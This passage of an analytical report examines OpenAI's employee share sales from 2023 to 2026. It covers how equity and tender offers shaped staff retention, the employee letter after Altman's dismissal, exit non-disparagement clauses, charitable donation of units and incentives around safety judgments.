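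The critics are therefore right that the nonprofit gave up most of its share of an extreme success, unless that success required the money OpenAI raised by removing the caps. The 2023 buyers had agreed to the caps when they bought, and they kept their stakes in that success without investing more money.

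## How the sale bore on staff incentives

The employees who sold in the 2023 tender continued to work at OpenAI, and most of them still had a stake in its success because they could not sell their unvested units. Nobody has published who sold, how much they kept or how long they stayed, so the evidence on how the money affected them is indirect and comes mostly from later sales.

### Cash as a reason to stay or to leave

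The Information described the 2023 sale as part of a "talent war", in which advances in generative AI were raising demand for specialists like OpenAI's 400 employees. A listed rival such as Google could pay them in stock they could sell on any trading day, whereas OpenAI's staff could sell their shares only when the company arranged it. A sale therefore removed one reason to accept a rival's offer.

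The cash from the sale also made leaving easier. An even split among all staff would have come to $750,000 each, enough to live on for years while starting a company or working for a charity. OpenAI's staff nearly doubled to about 770 by November 2023, so there was no mass exodus. But that growth doesn't show how the sale affected recruitment or retention, because ChatGPT's success would have attracted recruits anyway and headcount can rise even as people leave.

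Unvested units probably did more than cash to keep employees. By October investors were discussing a price about three times the spring price. At that price, an employee whose unvested units had been worth $1 million in the spring would have given up about $3 million by leaving before they vested. Employees who left kept their vested units, at least in principle, but the value of those units also depended on the next sale.

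### The $86 billion sale and Altman's dismissal

*ChatGPT maker OpenAI is in talks to sell employee shares* (Tan, Ludlow and Miller, 2023) reported in October 2023 that OpenAI was negotiating another staff sale, at a valuation of $86 billion. Thrive led the buyers. The offer was still open on 17 November, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Three days later Fortune (2023) reported that the offer was due to end in early December, that the buyers had not yet wired any money, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

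By then 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. Altman was back as chief executive within days. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024), OpenAI had completed the sale by mid-February 2024, later than planned but at the original price.

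In the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, said staff wanted Altman back because "they all have an interest in the for-profit". DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarised Business Insider interviews in which current and former staff said they disliked the idea of joining Microsoft, partly because of the money they stood to lose. Wccftech, drawing on the same interviews, added that Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and that one employee doubted it would make up for their lost equity.

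If these accounts are right, the threat was partly a bluff, because carrying it out would have destroyed the units staff were trying to protect. The threat made financial sense only if they expected the board to give in.

Other motives could explain just as well why employees signed the letter. Many may have been loyal to Altman or afraid that the company would collapse. They also had reason to distrust the board. PYMNTS reported that the signatories wrote that the directors had failed to provide evidence for their allegations. Emmett Shear, the board's newly appointed interim chief executive, said the way it removed Altman had "seriously damaged our trust". Some staff told Business Insider they had felt pressured to sign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later said many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support him.

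The staff numbers are evidence against the narrowest financial explanation, that people signed to protect the cash they were about to receive. OpenAI had about 400 employees in April, so at least 370 of the 770 had joined since then, and under the standard terms none of these recruits had vested units to sell. Only about 25 employees did not sign, so at least 345 signatories, nearly half, had no immediate payout at stake. They did have unvested units, however, which would have been worth little if the company had lost its staff.

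Sutskever's behaviour is also hard to explain by money alone. He helped remove Altman while the sale was open, then signed the letter three days later and said he deeply regretted his part. Any financial interest he had in the sale had not changed in those three days, but by then it looked as though OpenAI might fall apart.

The episode can't separate the motives any further, because Altman's return would save the sale, the company and people's jobs together. Separating them would require comparing employees who had similar views of the board but different amounts at stake, and almost everyone signed the employee letter. The episode does show a gap in the 2019 structure, which gave staff a financial stake but kept most directors from having one. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it needed the employees to run OpenAI.

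### OpenAI's control over sellers and leavers

The Aestas contract let OpenAI decide who could sell, but how it used that power in the 2023 sale is not public. *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) reported that earlier offers had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors. Goldman does not say which offers had these rules, so they may not have applied in 2023.

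In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI also pressured departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as writing that the ban lasted "for the rest of their lives". Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. People who refused to sign risked losing vested units. Gizmodo reported that some had a week to decide.

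Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents containing it, and Business Insider reported that Altman had signed one of them on 10 April 2023. The signed document shows that OpenAI had the power, at least on paper, to cancel vested units while it was completing the 2023 sale. It doesn't prove that Altman knew about the provision, since he could have signed without reading every clause.

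Within days of the first report, OpenAI told CNBC in a statement, which Quartz reproduced, that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the clauses bound both sides. It also said it would never take away vested equity.

OpenAI still controlled who could take part in tender offers. Vox had reported that when departing employees objected to the threat of having their equity cancelled, OpenAI warned that it might exclude them from future sales instead. For someone with no other way to sell, that would have been nearly as bad as losing the equity.

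In June 2024 OpenAI told staff that current and former employees could now take part equally in its annual tender offers. The SoftBank sale that December treated former employees better than earlier sales had, but still not equally. Goldman reported that current employees could each sell up to $10 million of stock, while former employees were guaranteed only $2 million if people offered more than SoftBank wanted. Working for a competitor no longer seemed to disqualify anyone. Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to found its rival Anthropic, appeared to be eligible.

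Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI's later statement implies that he kept it, but he could not have counted on that when he refused, so money clearly did not decide his case. Almost everyone who left before him apparently signed, however. He also remained bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined, so refusing did not leave him free to say everything he knew.

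### Donating units

OpenAI also controlled whether staff could give their units away. It let them donate units to charity in 2021 and 2022, then stopped (Field, 2025, *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*). After the SoftBank sale, it told employees to expect another opportunity soon, but then put this on hold indefinitely. Staff complained on the company's Slack and in all-hands meetings. One source said the delay was especially troubling because OpenAI had used charitable donation as a selling point when recruiting.

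People who sold in 2023 could donate the cash, but this may leave less for the charity than donating the shares, because donors in the United States can often avoid tax on the gain by giving an asset directly. The halt therefore mattered most to staff who had joined OpenAI planning to donate much of their equity.

Donations resumed in November 2025, after the recapitalization. OpenAI set a deadline shorter than the 20 business days usual for a tender offer, though it strongly recommended that donors consult a tax or financial adviser. Some people had fewer units left to give because they had not known a donation round was coming. The remaining units had gained value during the wait, from the price of about $430 at which staff sold in October to a fair market value of about $483 a month later. Field's source attributed part of the rise to OpenAI owing less of its future profits to its own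 nonprofit. If so, some of the extra value going to other charities came from that nonprofit, which controlled OpenAI.

### The staff sales of 2025 and 2026

The October 2025 sale was more than twenty times the size of the one in 2023. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk’s SpaceX* (2025), current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock to investors including Thrive, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX. Sharecast News (2025) reported that OpenAI had first aimed for $6 billion but raised the limit to $10.3 billion. Sellers used about two thirds of that limit.

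According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025), employees reportedly took the shortfall in sales as a sign of confidence in the company. That is plausible, and the price did rise for people who kept their shares. But the rules also limited sales, because sellers must have owned their shares for at least two years and could each sell no more than $30 million.

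OpenAI had tripled the limit on how much each person could sell, from $10 million to $30 million, at investors' request, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. More than 600 people sold shares, and about 75 of them reached the limit. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, while the others averaged around $8 million each. Some of the 75 might have sold more without the limit.

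The 2025 sale is a much better test than the 2023 one of whether cash makes people leave, because the sums involved would let almost anyone stop working. However, there is no public count of how many sellers left afterward. The largest holders' wealth still depended on OpenAI's valuation almost as much as before. Brockman said in court that he owned shares worth roughly $30 billion, a thousand times the most he could have sold in the sale.

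In August 2026 OpenAI bought the shares itself. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) put the amount at about $7 billion, a figure from one unnamed person. The price matched the $852 billion valuation from March. In earlier sales, according to CTech, outside investors such as Thrive and SoftBank had supplied the money.

Unlike in the 2023 sale, OpenAI paid for the buyback itself, with money it could have spent on computing or research. The amount equaled nearly 6 percent of what it raised in March. OpenAI evidently thought letting staff sell was worth the money. Javier Avalos, head of the private-market data firm Caplight, told reporters that companies come under pressure to let people sell vested stock they have held for some time.

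Not all employees want to sell their shares. 金融界 reported that Anthropic's staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that investors wanted to buy in a 2026 offer, possibly because some expected a better price after a stock market listing.

### Judging risks while holding equity

OpenAI's staff include the people who test its models for dangers and those who might object to a release. If faster commercial growth raises the price of their equity, they may lose money by urging caution. The effect on any one decision is probably small, since a single tester's report rarely changes the company's valuation. Pressure from colleagues seems a greater danger, because anyone who calls for a delay knows it could threaten the next sale and their colleagues' savings.

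Equity also gives staff a reason to prevent disasters, because a serious accident could wipe out its value. But they would lose only their equity, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI system could fall on people outside the company. The 2023 profit caps somewhat reduced this imbalance by limiting what equity holders could gain from success.

OpenAI argues that it could not have pursued its mission without a for-profit business. In a reply to Musk's lawsuit, it wrote that he had given it no chance of success unless it raised billions of dollars. This mainly supports taking investors' money, but competition for researchers, which OpenAI had cited in 2019, is also a good reason to give staff equity. Anthropic gives staff equity too, and matches some of their donations of it. A company offering only salaries would probably lose safety researchers as well as other staff, but none of this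 justifies requiring employees to stay silent to keep their vested pay.

Staff sales may also make dissent easier, since someone who has sold part of a stake has less to lose by objecting. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months. Many of them left soon after the sale at an $86 billion valuation paid out, but their departures also coincided with open disputes over safety. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led the team on controlling future AI systems, resigned and said that OpenAI was not on course to be ready for its next models. The timing is therefore weak evidence about the role of cash. When critics leave, the company also loses the people most likely to object from inside.

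In April 2025, nine former OpenAI employees joined more than 20 other people in urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in the company's planned restructuring (Goldman, 2025). The restructuring was likely to make OpenAI equity more valuable, so any of the nine who still held some were arguing against their own financial interest.

Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, had about $700,000 of its shares that he could not sell until after a stock market listing. In *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026), he called them a "huge proportion" of his net worth. The unsold shares did not stop him from writing publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advising former colleagues to sell when they could. However, his complaint was about price rather than safety, and the publicity may have helped him because he was starting a business to sell training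 data to those same companies. He suspected that most of his former colleagues went to work and didn't think too hard about such things.
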